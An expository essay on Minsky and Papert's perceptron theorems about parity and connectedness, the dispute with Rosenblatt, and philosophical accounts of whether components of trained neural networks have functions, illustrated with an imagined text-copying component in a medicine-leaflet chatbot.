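- Add up the totals of all these versions. A sum of positive numbers is positive, and a sum of numbers that are zero or negative is zero or negative, so the combined perceptron also computes parity. In it, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
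- A picture with n black points satisfies "n choose j" of the masks with j points, which is a polynomial of degree j in n. The combined total is therefore a polynomial in n, and its degree is at most the size K of the largest mask.
- This polynomial has to be positive for n = 1, not for n = 2, positive again for n = 3, and so on up to |R|. It switches |R| times, and a polynomial of degree K can switch at most K times. Hence K is at least |R|.

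For two points and order 1, the polynomial would have to be a straight line that rises above zero and comes back down, which is the same contradiction as in the four inequalities. The first two steps generalize to the *group-invariance theorem*, which applies to any task that some group of rearrangements leaves unchanged. Most geometrical tasks are of this kind, since a triangle remains a triangle when it moves. The theorem implies that if a perceptron of order 1 must give the same output wherever a figure lies, it can only test whether the figure's area is above or below some limit.

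A perceptron built from masks needs every possible mask to compute parity, so the number of masks doubles with each point added to the retina. The weights can be 1 for each single point, −2 for each pair, 4 for each triple, and so on, doubling in size each time. Minsky and Papert proved that no choice of weights with a fixed gap between the odd and even totals can grow more slowly on average. A retina of 20 points needs about a million masks, with a largest weight of 524,288. The 400 sensory units of Rosenblatt's Mark I would need more than 10¹²⁰ masks. Storing the weights would take more memory than storing a complete list of the even pictures.

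### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert cared more about connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, than about parity, which is a task about counting. Connectedness is simple to state and plainly geometrical. Their easiest result about it concerns perceptrons whose partial predicates each depend on only a small patch of the retina. The proof compares four figures, which can be drawn with three long horizontal bars. At each end of the bars, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if one link goes up and the other goes down, but if both go the same way, one bar is separate from the other two.

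No patch is large enough to contain both ends, so each patch's contribution to the total depends on at most one link. When both links are up, the figure is disconnected and the total must be at or below the threshold. Turning either link down on its own connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Turning both down adds the two increases together, and the perceptron wrongly classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. Deciding whether these figures are connected requires computing exclusive-or, with the two links as inputs.

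Perceptrons whose partial predicates can look at widely scattered points are also limited in judging connectedness, but showing this takes a different proof. David Huffman suggested one to Minsky and Papert, using a network of switches he designed that is connected exactly when an even number of them are on. A perceptron that could judge connectedness could therefore also judge parity. Minsky and Papert's own proof showed that the order must grow at least as fast as the cube root of |R|, and they soon improved this bound to the square root. For a retina of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges are joined, some partial predicates must each look at many hundreds of points.

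### A hard task for which machine?

Both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer program. To compute parity, it goes through the points one at a time and stores a single bit, which it flips at every black point. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert gave a program that scans the picture, traces each boundary it meets, and needs to store only two positions. For a picture of about a million points, this takes little more than 40 bits of storage.

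Adding a second layer greatly reduces the number of units needed to compute parity. The first layer has one threshold unit for each number j from 0 to |R| − 1, which turns on when more than j points are black. The second layer adds the outputs of these units with weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. When n points are black, the first n units are on, so the sum is 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even. The Mark I's retina would need 400 such units instead of 10¹²⁰ masks. Each unit depends on the whole retina, so the theorem about order still holds, but it does not indicate that so few units would be enough.

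A task therefore has an order only in relation to a kind of machine. The description "true if the number is odd" does not imply any limits by itself. Minsky and Papert openly said that they needed to restrict the machine's parts to have a theory at all. They brought in structure to make difficulty precise, whereas Rosenblatt had used tasks to decide what to measure.

The wording of a task also doesn't indicate its order. Suppose the retina is divided into three regions, A, B and C. The statements "A has more black points than C" and "B has more black points than C" each have order 1, but the order of the statement that both are true grows without limit as the retina grows. Two threshold units and a third that combines their outputs could compute it.

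### A dispute about cost

Rosenblatt's 1962 proof that a perceptron can solve any classification of pictures seems to contradict Minsky and Papert's findings. The proof uses one A-unit for every possible picture. Each unit has an excitatory connection from every point that is on in its picture and an inhibitory connection from every point that is off. Its threshold equals the number of excitatory connections, so it fires only for that picture. The trainer then sets the unit's weight to +1 or −1, depending on the picture's class.

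The two results are consistent because each of these A-units takes input from the whole retina, and their number doubles with each point added to the retina. Rosenblatt called the construction "clearly uneconomical and of little practical interest". He also noted that a perceptron with no A-units, whose sensory units connect directly to the response unit, cannot represent every classification. This limit, which exclusive-or illustrates, was in print seven years before *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's list of the deficiencies of three-layer perceptrons began with excessive size and excessive learning time.

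Rosenblatt's example of excessive size resembles the contrast between computing parity with masks and computing it by counting. A three-layer perceptron that had to output the sum of a million digits would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits. A system that attended to one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 10⁸ states. Rosenblatt hoped that perceptrons with more layers or with feedback would learn to break a scene into parts in a similar way, but he admitted he did not know whether they could.

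Both sides agreed that a large enough perceptron can do anything. Minsky and Papert objected that perceptron theorists had not measured the resources this would take. They applied the same criticism to the convergence theorem. A practical perceptron has finitely many settings, so trying them all in turn would also find a solution eventually, and what matters is how much faster the perceptron finds one. For some geometrical tasks, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. Minsky and Papert thought that a perceptron could improve well with practice if its partial predicates suited its task. They criticized the hope that a general-purpose perceptron with randomly chosen parts could learn a hard task, arguing that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

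This warning applies most to the genotypic approach, which deliberately wires the network without reference to the task. If the task's order grows with the retina but the number of connections per A-unit does not, enlarging both the retina and the perceptron will never produce a perfect solution, even if a small random perceptron performs respectably and its designer expects a larger one to do better.

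### Counting the possible tasks

Thomas Cover published a result in 1965 that belongs to both approaches. Suppose a threshold unit has d adjustable weights, counting its threshold as one of them, and must divide N pictures into two classes. If the pictures are in general position, which roughly means that they have no special alignments, the number of divisions that some setting of the weights can achieve is

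C(N, d) = 2 × [sum of "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to d − 1]

Two binary inputs give N = 4 pictures, and two weights plus a threshold give d = 3, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide four pictures into two classes, and the two that the unit cannot compute are exclusive-or and its negation. With three inputs, the corners of the cube have special alignments because four of them lie on each face. The formula then gives only an upper limit, 128 of the 256 possible tasks, and the true number is 104.

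The formula also shows that the unit can achieve every division when N is at most d, but only half of them when N is twice d. A unit with 1,000 adjustable weights can therefore learn any labelling of 1,000 pictures in general position, half of the labellings of 2,000, and almost none of the labellings of 3,000.

Like Rosenblatt's theory, the count depends only on a physical quantity, the number of adjustable weights, and it covers all tasks at once. Rosenblatt's result about randomly chosen classifications relied on an upper bound of this sort by R. D. Joseph and Louise Hay. Like the theorems of Minsky and Papert, the count gives a limit that holds regardless of training. But Minsky and Papert were dissatisfied with counting, because treating pictures as points in a space of many dimensions "loses the geometric individuality of the patterns". We can't tell from the number 14 which two tasks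 are missing. The four inequalities let us identify one of them, but not work out how few exceptions there are.

### What the two camps made of the theorems

The order of a task concerns getting every possible picture right, which leaves out much of what interested Rosenblatt. On a large retina whose points are black or white at random, almost every picture contains an isolated black point, so a perceptron that always answers "not connected" will be right nearly every time, even though connectedness has no finite order. There may also be good perceptrons that fail only on rare pictures, and the order doesn't distinguish them from this poor one.

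The analysis also leaves out tolerance of damage. If the parity perceptron made of masks loses the mask that covers the whole retina, it gets one picture wrong, while losing the mask for a single point makes it get a quarter of all pictures wrong. This difference would matter to anyone interested in how a brain survives injury, but it has no bearing on the order of parity.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, used interviews with several participants to describe how the two camps interpreted the results. H. D. Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and cannot easily tell which of the two spirals on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Block argued that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception and would have thought less of a machine that surpassed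 it.

The disagreement in this exchange was about what the perceptron was for, and nobody disputed a proof. Failing at parity is a defect in a general-purpose pattern recogniser but counts slightly in favour of a model of the brain. The public had heard about the more ambitious purpose. After a press release in 1958, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its device eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

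Block's reply is more convincing for parity than for connectedness. People struggle with intricate spirals, but they see at a glance that a cup and a saucer are two things. Rosenblatt himself regarded separating a figure from its surroundings as a serious unsolved problem and, as Olazaran shows, returned to it repeatedly.

The camps also disagreed about the simplest perceptron's role in research. Block called it a "temporary handhold" that Minsky and Papert had mistaken for the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who led another early neural network group, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons so narrowly that they could prove perceptrons did nothing, and that the networks his group studied were already far more complicated. Early researchers knew that adding one intermediate AND unit is enough to compute exclusive-or. But they lacked a reliable way to *train* networks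 with intermediate layers, and by the mid-1960s both Widrow's group and one at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to other work.

Minsky and Papert had no theorems about deeper networks comparable to their theorems on order. In 1967 they admitted that they did not understand such machines very well, and conjectured that recognising connectedness would still need an enormous number of units. In the book they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important problem to confirm or reject this. The judgement was wrong, since networks with many trained layers now run chatbots and image recognisers. The averaging argument that produced their best results did not support it either, because that argument does not apply to the weights inside a second layer.

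Funding intensified the dispute. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 perceptron researchers were seeking money for bigger machines that didn't seem to be leading to progress, and Papert later acknowledged some hostility behind the project. Olazaran concludes that nothing in the theorems compelled anyone to abandon neural networks, and that the outcome depended on which side could gain more allies. He is right that the theorems did not settle the future of deeper networks, but they did prove a narrower result that does not depend on either side's support. If each unit sees only a fixed number of points, a single weighted vote of the units cannot determine parity or connectedness on retinas of every size.

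## Do trained networks have purposes, and where would these come from?

In the dispute over parity, the perceptron's purpose came entirely from what people wanted it to be, either a model of the brain or a general-purpose pattern recogniser. In present networks, purposes might also come from training, which produces internal parts that nobody planned. Several philosophers think training can give those parts functions, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping.

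### One object, two natures

Peter Kroes, Anthonie Meijers and others developed the dual-nature view of technical artefacts, the things people make for practical use, in a research programme centred on Delft University of Technology. On this view, an artefact is a physical structure that obeys natural laws and has a function rooted in human intentions. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Kroes's point that a physical description may explain how the object works, but that without its function the object is no longer a technical artefact.

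*The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (De Ridder 2006) examines in detail one of Kroes's examples, the Newcomen steam engine. Steam takes up far more room than water, so spraying cold water into a closed cylinder of steam condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum. Air pressure then drives the piston, which moves a large beam that works a pump. This explanation shows that the engine *can* drive pumps, but not that it is *for* driving pumps. Kroes tried to derive the second claim from the first by adding rules of action, such as "to drive a water pump, use a Newcomen engine". De Ridder replies that such rules are too easy to justify, since someone who feels like acting the rock star could rationally use an electric guitar to smash a loudspeaker, even though guitars are not for smashing loudspeakers.

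De Ridder concludes that Kroes had mixed up two tasks: explaining how a structure enables a thing to do something, and justifying the claim that the thing has a certain function. Structure is enough for the first, but the second requires facts about designers, users or history. A worn-out light bulb still has the function of giving light, although its structure no longer lets it do so. Structure does limit which functions a thing can have, since a designer cannot make a heap of matchsticks into a spacecraft just by intending it to be one.

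Terfloth and colleagues tested whether people benefit from hearing about both natures. Trained explainers taught the board game *Quarto!* to 104 students. Some explainers concentrated on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and significance, and some connected the two. The two one-sided explanations worked equally well. Students who heard the connected version knew no more facts about the game but were better at applying what they knew. The effect was small, accounting for under 5 per cent of the variation in scores, and a board game is an easy case because somebody wrote its rules on purpose.

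Vaccari (2011) objects that the programme is mainly a theory of when people may ascribe functions, so an artefact's material matters only as a condition for ascribing one. The objection is stronger for neural networks than for steam engines, because nobody put most parts of a trained network there to do anything in particular, as an engineer did with the steam valve.

### Grown rather than designed

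Engineers choose a network's architecture (the layout of its units and connections), training data and training objective, but training produces the parts that researchers find inside, such as a group of units that responds to dates. This is why people often say networks are grown rather than designed.

The contrast concerns the parts much more than the whole. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) applies a scheme by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas to AI systems. The scheme identifies an artefact by its function, an operational principle (the rules by which its components work together to perform the function) and a normal configuration of those components. The paper calls the transfer to AI quite natural, and it is natural enough for the function of a whole system, such as sorting job applications. The operational principle is harder to identify,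 because engineers know how each layer passes numbers to the next but usually don't know how the trained parts work together to rank one applicant above another.

Something that is grown can still have a purpose. Farmers grow wheat for bread. The gluten proteins in a grain store food for the seedling, and in dough they trap the gas that makes a loaf rise. Bakers relied on them for thousands of years without knowing that proteins existed. Whether trapping gas is a *function* of gluten, or only something it does that bakers find useful, depends on where functions come from. The same question arises for the parts of a network.

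### A component that copies

The possible answers are easier to compare using an imaginary component. A company trains a language model to predict text. Text is full of repetition, and training produces a component that uses this. It finds earlier occurrences of the current words and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Adeyemi" and reaches "Inspector" again, the component makes "Adeyemi" more likely.

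The company then deploys the model to answer patients' questions about medicine leaflets. One leaflet contains the words "the maximum dose is 40 mg". When the model's answer reaches "the maximum dose is", the component makes "40" more likely, and the patient gets the right figure.

Two things later go wrong. A storage fault alters some of the weights, and the component starts to make the word *before* the earlier occurrence more likely, instead of the word after it. On another day, with the weights intact, a patient writes "I think the maximum dose is 400 mg, so may I take five tablets?" The component finds this most recent occurrence and makes "400" more likely.

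### Intentions and use plans

Philosophers trace the functions of artefacts to several sources. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists designers' intentions, users' practices and goals, causal roles (such as a spam filter's in an email system), and histories of selection and use. *Theories of Technical Functions* sorts theories into intentional, causal-role and evolutionist accounts, and argues that the more developed theories combine them.

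One such combination is the ICE theory, named after the three accounts. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, build it on the idea of a use plan, a series of considered actions with objects that somebody takes to reach a goal. Filling the pot and spooning coffee into the filter belong to a use plan for a percolator. A person justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to an item as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if all of the following hold:

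- **I:** The person believes that the item can φ, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because the item can φ.
- **C:** The person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
- **E:** The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer held them.

The second condition excludes the matchstick spacecraft. The third separates an item's functions from other things it can do. For example, designers communicate plans for travelling by car but not for using a car to make noise.

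On this theory, functions are relative to plans. The same aspirin tablet is a painkiller in one plan and a blood thinner in another. Houkes and Vermaas limit this relativity by distinguishing proper use, which follows a socially established plan, from alternative use. Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver is alternative use, so it doesn't make the screwdriver a tin opener. The distinction also lets them explain malfunction, since proper use isn't always effective. They admit that an item with many uses, such as a mobile phone, may belong to many definite plans at once or clearly to none. A general-purpose chatbot is an even more extreme case.

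The leaflet chatbot is an easier case. The company's plan is for users to upload the leaflet, type a question and read the answer. The company believes that the model can answer such questions, has test results to support this, and has published instructions. Answering questions about leaflets is therefore the chatbot's function, even though it was trained to predict text.

The copying component meets none of these conditions, because nobody knows it is there. Clint Hurshman made the general argument in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 reply, reports his argument as being that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work.

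The conclusion follows if a part's function requires beliefs about that part, but the engineers' ignorance need not last. Suppose a researcher discovers the copying component and confirms by intervention what it does, and the company then begins to use its activity to highlight the sentence in the leaflet that an answer came from. The company now has a plan that relies on the component, and it has beliefs about the component and evidence for them. By the ICE conditions, it may ascribe a function to the component. This can happen without any change in the component because the theory states when a *person* is justified in ascribing a function. Hurshman's argument therefore applies to a part only until researchers understand and use it.

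### Does training select?

In selected-effect theories, a part has a purpose if a selection process kept it for its effect, regardless of anyone's beliefs. Whether training is such a process depends on how strictly one defines selection.

Around 1900 the French philosopher Edmond Goblot proposed a very broad definition of function, on which evolution and human design both select one possibility over others for its advantage. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, thinks this conflates expected advantages with actual ones. When Samuel Henshall invented a twisted corkscrew in 1795, the first one had the function of opening bottles before any corkscrew of that type had opened one. It existed because of an advantage Henshall expected, whereas butterflies have eyespots because eyespots actually benefited earlier butterflies. Garson concludes that a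 selected effect requires something like a real history of differential reproduction or retention because of that effect, and that biological functions and artefact functions need separate theories.

Trained networks don't fit neatly on either side of this division. The network as a whole is an artefact that people make for advantages they expect, but its parts have already been tested, because training tries the weights on example after example. Garson's generalised selected-effect theory suits these parts in one respect, because it allows things to gain functions by being retained as well as by reproducing, and weights persist without copying themselves.

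Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be kept, so a configuration's function is what it does to reduce that error. They use this claim to support another about what a model's internal states represent, but one can accept the first without the second. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the similar principle that the function of a feature stabilised by learning is to do whatever caused learning to stabilise it. By this principle, the copying component's function is to make the word that followed the current word earlier in the text more likely to be predicted next. This is more specific than predicting text, just as the heart's function of pumping blood is more specific than leaving descendants.

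The obvious objection is that mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in a direction that it has calculated to be better. A small example shows the difference. Suppose the model must choose between two names, and the copying component adds a score s to the right one, whose probability is then 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss, the error that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds the slope of the loss at the current s and applies the update

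s → s − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. At s = 0 the component has no influence and the probability is 0.5. The slope is −0.5, so with η = 1 the new score is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. The next step raises the score to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. A blind procedure would instead try random changes to s and keep those that lowered the loss.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard the difference as irrelevant, because either procedure creates a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That reason is not enough for anyone who accepts Garson's argument about the corkscrew. In the first step, the procedure adopted a score of 0.5 before that score had ever improved a prediction. Like Henshall's corkscrew, the change came about because of a future advantage, although a formula took the place of the inventor's expectation.

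By later training steps, the component has already been affecting predictions. If copying had mostly made them worse, the slope would have changed sign and training would have weakened the component. Its survival through many thousands of examples therefore depends on what it did. Its past effects don't explain why it first appeared, but selection doesn't explain why a mutation first appears either. So the selected-effect account is plausible for parts that training kept when it could have removed them, but weak for a part that appeared in the last few steps.

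Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, approaches the question from evolutionary theory and explicitly includes neural networks. In his account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary, some states persist longer than others, and each state's persistence resembles that of recent states. Arthur illustrates this with a lock of 23 letter wheels that must spell a phrase. At one random guess per second, a search that starts afresh each time would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, the search takes about 23 × 26 seconds, or ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right one at a time.

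Some theorists hold that selection requires a population of competing individuals, and Garson's generalised theory includes such a requirement, but training usually modifies a single network. Arthur replies that the lock example also involves only one lock. One could also treat the network's connections as a population competing for influence over its output.

Arthur accepts that the gradient biases the variation in a network and compares this with selective breeding, which biologists still count as selection. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, whereas gradient descent calculates a change before making it. His emphasis on persistence is also incomplete. A selected-effect function requires that a part persist *because of* its effect, but a weight with no effect on the loss also persists, since its slope is zero and gradient descent alone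 will never change it.

Even that is not enough. Butlin repeats an example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, though poisoning repairers is not the leak's function. Nicholas Shea, whom Butlin follows, avoids such cases by listing the processes that confer functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of accepting every way in which an effect can preserve its cause. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about results. The list looks a little arbitrary, but it includes the training of networks and excludes the gas leak.

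### Functions without goals

A part can have a function without the whole system having a goal. The heart, for example, has a function but doesn't pursue anything. Butlin uses this distinction between functions and goals to separate two kinds of training.

In supervised learning, the trainer gives the correct output for each input, and the network's output has no influence on the next input. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In reinforcement learning, the network receives a reward rather than a correct answer, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

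R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the new situation, a′ the best action there, and γ a discount on later rewards. Suppose one move in a game earns 1 point and ends the round, while another earns nothing but leads to a position worth 10 points. With γ at 0.9 and the second move's estimate starting at 0, the expression is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate climbs towards 9, and the system comes to prefer the move that earns nothing immediately.

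Butlin argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning has goals, because it produces outputs *for* their contribution to later reward. On this view, AlexNet has no goals, although its parts have functions. A network trained by supervised learning to imitate a game-player's every move would have no goals either, despite behaving identically, because its training never responded to the consequences of a move. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks goals should make a difference to what a system does, but it follows if training history determines whether a system has goals.

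Butlin puts language models trained only to predict the next word in the same class as AlexNet. When people use them to write long texts, each word becomes part of the next input, but nothing in their training rewarded them for exploiting this. Most chatbots now in use are different because they also go through reinforcement learning on complete answers or on tasks with many steps. This training can reinforce an early word or action because of what it makes possible later. By Butlin's criterion these systems seem to have goals, though which goals depends on what the rewards actually favoured.

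### Causal roles and failure

On Cummins's account, if the copying component helps the chatbot answer questions about leaflets, and an analysis of that capacity cites its copying, then copying is the component's function relative to that analysis. The account requires neither beliefs nor a history of selection. A researcher can check whether the component helps by switching it off and seeing whether the answers get worse.

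However, the account provides no standard of failure. The component also contributes to the chatbot's capacity to repeat patients' mistakes, and copying "400" is its function relative to an analysis of that capacity. After the storage fault, the component can no longer copy, so, like the paper cutter's unit with its decayed weight, it has lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Defenders of Cummins who want to allow for dysfunction have to add a standard from outside the account.

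### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* takes the standard from the people who use the system. A system has a deployment function to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. This account requires intentions only about the whole system, so Hurshman's point about the engineers' ignorance is no longer an objection.

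The paper draws an analogy with ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern researchers have traced this durability to minerals that form tiny plates and resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of such structures, but according to the paper, forming them was still the minerals' function because it helped the concrete serve the Romans' purpose.

The analogy does not clearly favour deployment over selection. If Roman builders kept a recipe because earlier walls had survived the sea, then the minerals were also there because of a past effect, and a selected-effect theorist would ascribe the same function to them. The first wall built to this recipe would be a cleaner test because, like Henshall's first corkscrew, it had a purpose but no track record. That wall seems to have been for withstanding the sea, but it is less clear that its minerals had a function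 of their own. Someone on Hurshman's side could say that the minerals merely explain why the wall did its job.

The paper gives two main reasons for preferring deployment functions to the alternatives. Unlike causal roles, they allow for malfunction, because a component can fail to make its characteristic contribution to what the system is supposed to do. Unlike selected effects, they match the aims of interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how components help or hinder a model in its present use.

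Read literally, the definition gives a component a function only if it *contributes* to the system's use, and the copying component contributes nothing after the storage fault. The first reason therefore works only if we judge the component's "characteristic" contribution by comparison with working versions of it. We can usually do this for a commercial model, because the same weights worked before the fault and undamaged copies are running on other machines. A component that never worked in any copy would have no characteristic contribution, so it could not malfunction.

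The definition of a system's function is also very broad. If a swindler uses the chatbot to write fraudulent letters, then writing them is one of its deployment functions, and any component that makes it refuse interferes with that function. Houkes and Vermaas's distinction between proper and alternative use would help here, since the swindler's plan has no social standing. Their demand for evidence would help too. A firm that sells the chatbot as a predictor of lottery numbers has deployed it for that purpose but has not given it that function, just as the mad designer did not make a spacecraft.

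The second reason is sound for repair but weaker for diagnosis. Training kept the component because it followed the text, and this explains why it copied "400" better than the company's wish for accurate answers does.

### The copying component on each account

The table applies the accounts to the same component. For selected effects, it assumes that training consisted only of predicting text.

| Source of function | The component's function | After the storage fault | When it copies the patient's "400" |
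|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, before anyone discovers the component | None | The chatbot malfunctions, but the component has no function to fail at | The same |
| Intentions, once the company relies on the component | Whatever the plan relies on, here copying from the leaflet | Malfunction | Malfunction, since the figure did not come from the leaflet |
| Selection by training | To make the word that came next before more likely | Malfunction | No malfunction |
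| Causal role (Cummins) | Whatever it contributes to the capacity under analysis | It has lost its function | No malfunction |
| Deployment | To help answer questions by copying | Malfunction, by comparison with intact copies | Unclear |

The unclear entry depends on how one words the function. If the function is to copy what came next, the component did so perfectly and the result was merely unwanted, but if it is to copy correct information, the component failed. The definition of a deployment function does not settle which wording is right, because copying contributes to good answers under both. Selected-effect theories have a similar difficulty, since one can describe a toad's visual cells as responding to flies or to small, dark, moving things. Training on text at least supports the first wording here, because copying a false figure lowered the loss as much as copying a true one whenever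 the text went on to repeat it.

The answer in the selected-effect row also depends on its assumption. If the company had trained the model further on question answering, and had rewarded answers that kept to the leaflet, the component would have survived two rounds of selection with different standards. If it survived the second round because it carried figures over from leaflets, it acquired a more specific function there, and copying "400" might count as a malfunction after all. Finding out would require knowing what the component did during each round, which the finished weights do not record.

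The two incidents call for different repairs. After the storage fault, an engineer can restore the component from an intact copy. When the component copies "400", it does so in every instance of the model, and comparing weights will reveal no damage. The company has to change the component, train the model further or change how patients use it. Calling both incidents malfunctions would be misleading if it led the engineer to look for a broken part in the second case.

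The weights alone don't determine what the component is for. Suppose a second company buys the same weights and uses them to complete the lines of old plays, where repeating a character's mistake is correct. The component has the same history and structure at both companies, so its selected-effect function is the same. But its deployment function differs, and copying a false figure counts as a fault, if at all, only at the first company.

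## Does a network's causal structure settle what it computes?

The company with the medicine leaflets and the company with the old plays run the same weights for different purposes, so people may disagree about what a network is for. The two-input unit in the paper cutter raises doubt about a more basic claim, that a complete account of a network's causes and effects establishes what it computes. If that claim is right, a researcher who knows every weight and the result of every possible intervention has nothing more to find out about the computation.

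### AND or OR?

Suppose each of the unit's wires carries a high or low voltage, and the output wire is high only when both input wires are high. Whether the unit computes AND depends on which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
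| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Suppose a unit's output wire goes high when both input wires are high and stays low otherwise. If high means 1 and low means 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes AND. If high means 0 and low means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the unit computes OR. The unit's weights and threshold don't settle which function it computes, because they only explain why the output wire goes high when it does.

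In the cutter, the difference looks harmless because "the blade falls if both buttons are down" and "the blade stays up if at least one button is free" describe the same behaviour. It matters more when the symbols stand for different things. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) discusses the philosopher Michael Rescorla's example of a program that finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Given the numerals "115" and "20", it produces "5", which is correct if the numerals are decimal. In base thirteen they stand for 187 and 26, whose largest common divisor is 1, so the same steps give a wrong answer.

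Rapaport also recalls Jerry Fodor's imaginary pair of computers, one playing chess and the other simulating the Six Day War, whose internal steps are identical. He leaves open whether an algorithm has the form "do P", in which case the computers run the same algorithm, or "to accomplish goal G, do P", in which case they run different ones.

A defender of the causal view can widen the description to include whatever the wires connect to, such as the buttons and the blade. The description of a language model has to be widened too, because the model's inputs are numbers and a separate vocabulary list pairs each number with a piece of text. Someone who had the weights but not the list could run the model without being told which numbers stood for "dose" or "tablet". Widening the description is reasonable, but the claim is then about a network together with its surroundings.

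### Could a stone compute?

According to early theories, a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that, by this test, almost any system carries out almost any computation. Searle's example was a wall, which would count as running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's steps.

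A stone warming in the sun shows how easily physical states can be matched to a computation. Suppose the stone is at 10 degrees at noon and at 11, 12 and 13 degrees over the next three hours. Suppose also that 10 degrees stands for "both inputs off, output off", 11 and 12 stand for the two cases of "one input on, output off", and 13 stands for "both inputs on, output on". The stone has then gone through all four cases of AND, and if we changed what the temperatures stand for, the same warming would count as computing exclusive-or.

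The usual reply is that an implementation must support counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. If somebody had released the first button at the last step, the cutter's unit would have switched its output off. No such statement is true of the stone, because no part of it corresponds to the first input. David Chalmers therefore required the system to divide into parts, one for each component of the computation's state, whose causal relations match the computation's rules. This requirement excludes the stone, but it doesn't settle whether the voltages compute AND or OR, since both readings support counterfactuals equally well.

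### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines precisely what it means for causal structures to match. In its framework, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that produces its value from those of other variables. Running the model means working out all the values in order. An intervention replaces one or more of the rules, most simply with a fixed value.

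Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as an algorithm. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Between them the maps must cover every state and every permitted intervention of H. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every permitted intervention i on L,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

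This means a researcher gets the same answer whether they intervene on the network and translate the result or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, such agreement does not reveal where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive abstraction* does reveal this, because it sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, ignores any left over, and translates each group by itself.

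For example, take a task with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if the first two inputs are related in the same way as the last two, so that both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B₁ equals B₂. The following network is a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues describe:

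- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- y = k₁ + k₂, where 0 means yes and 1 means no

Under the proposed translation, B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. The units k₁ and k₂ correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

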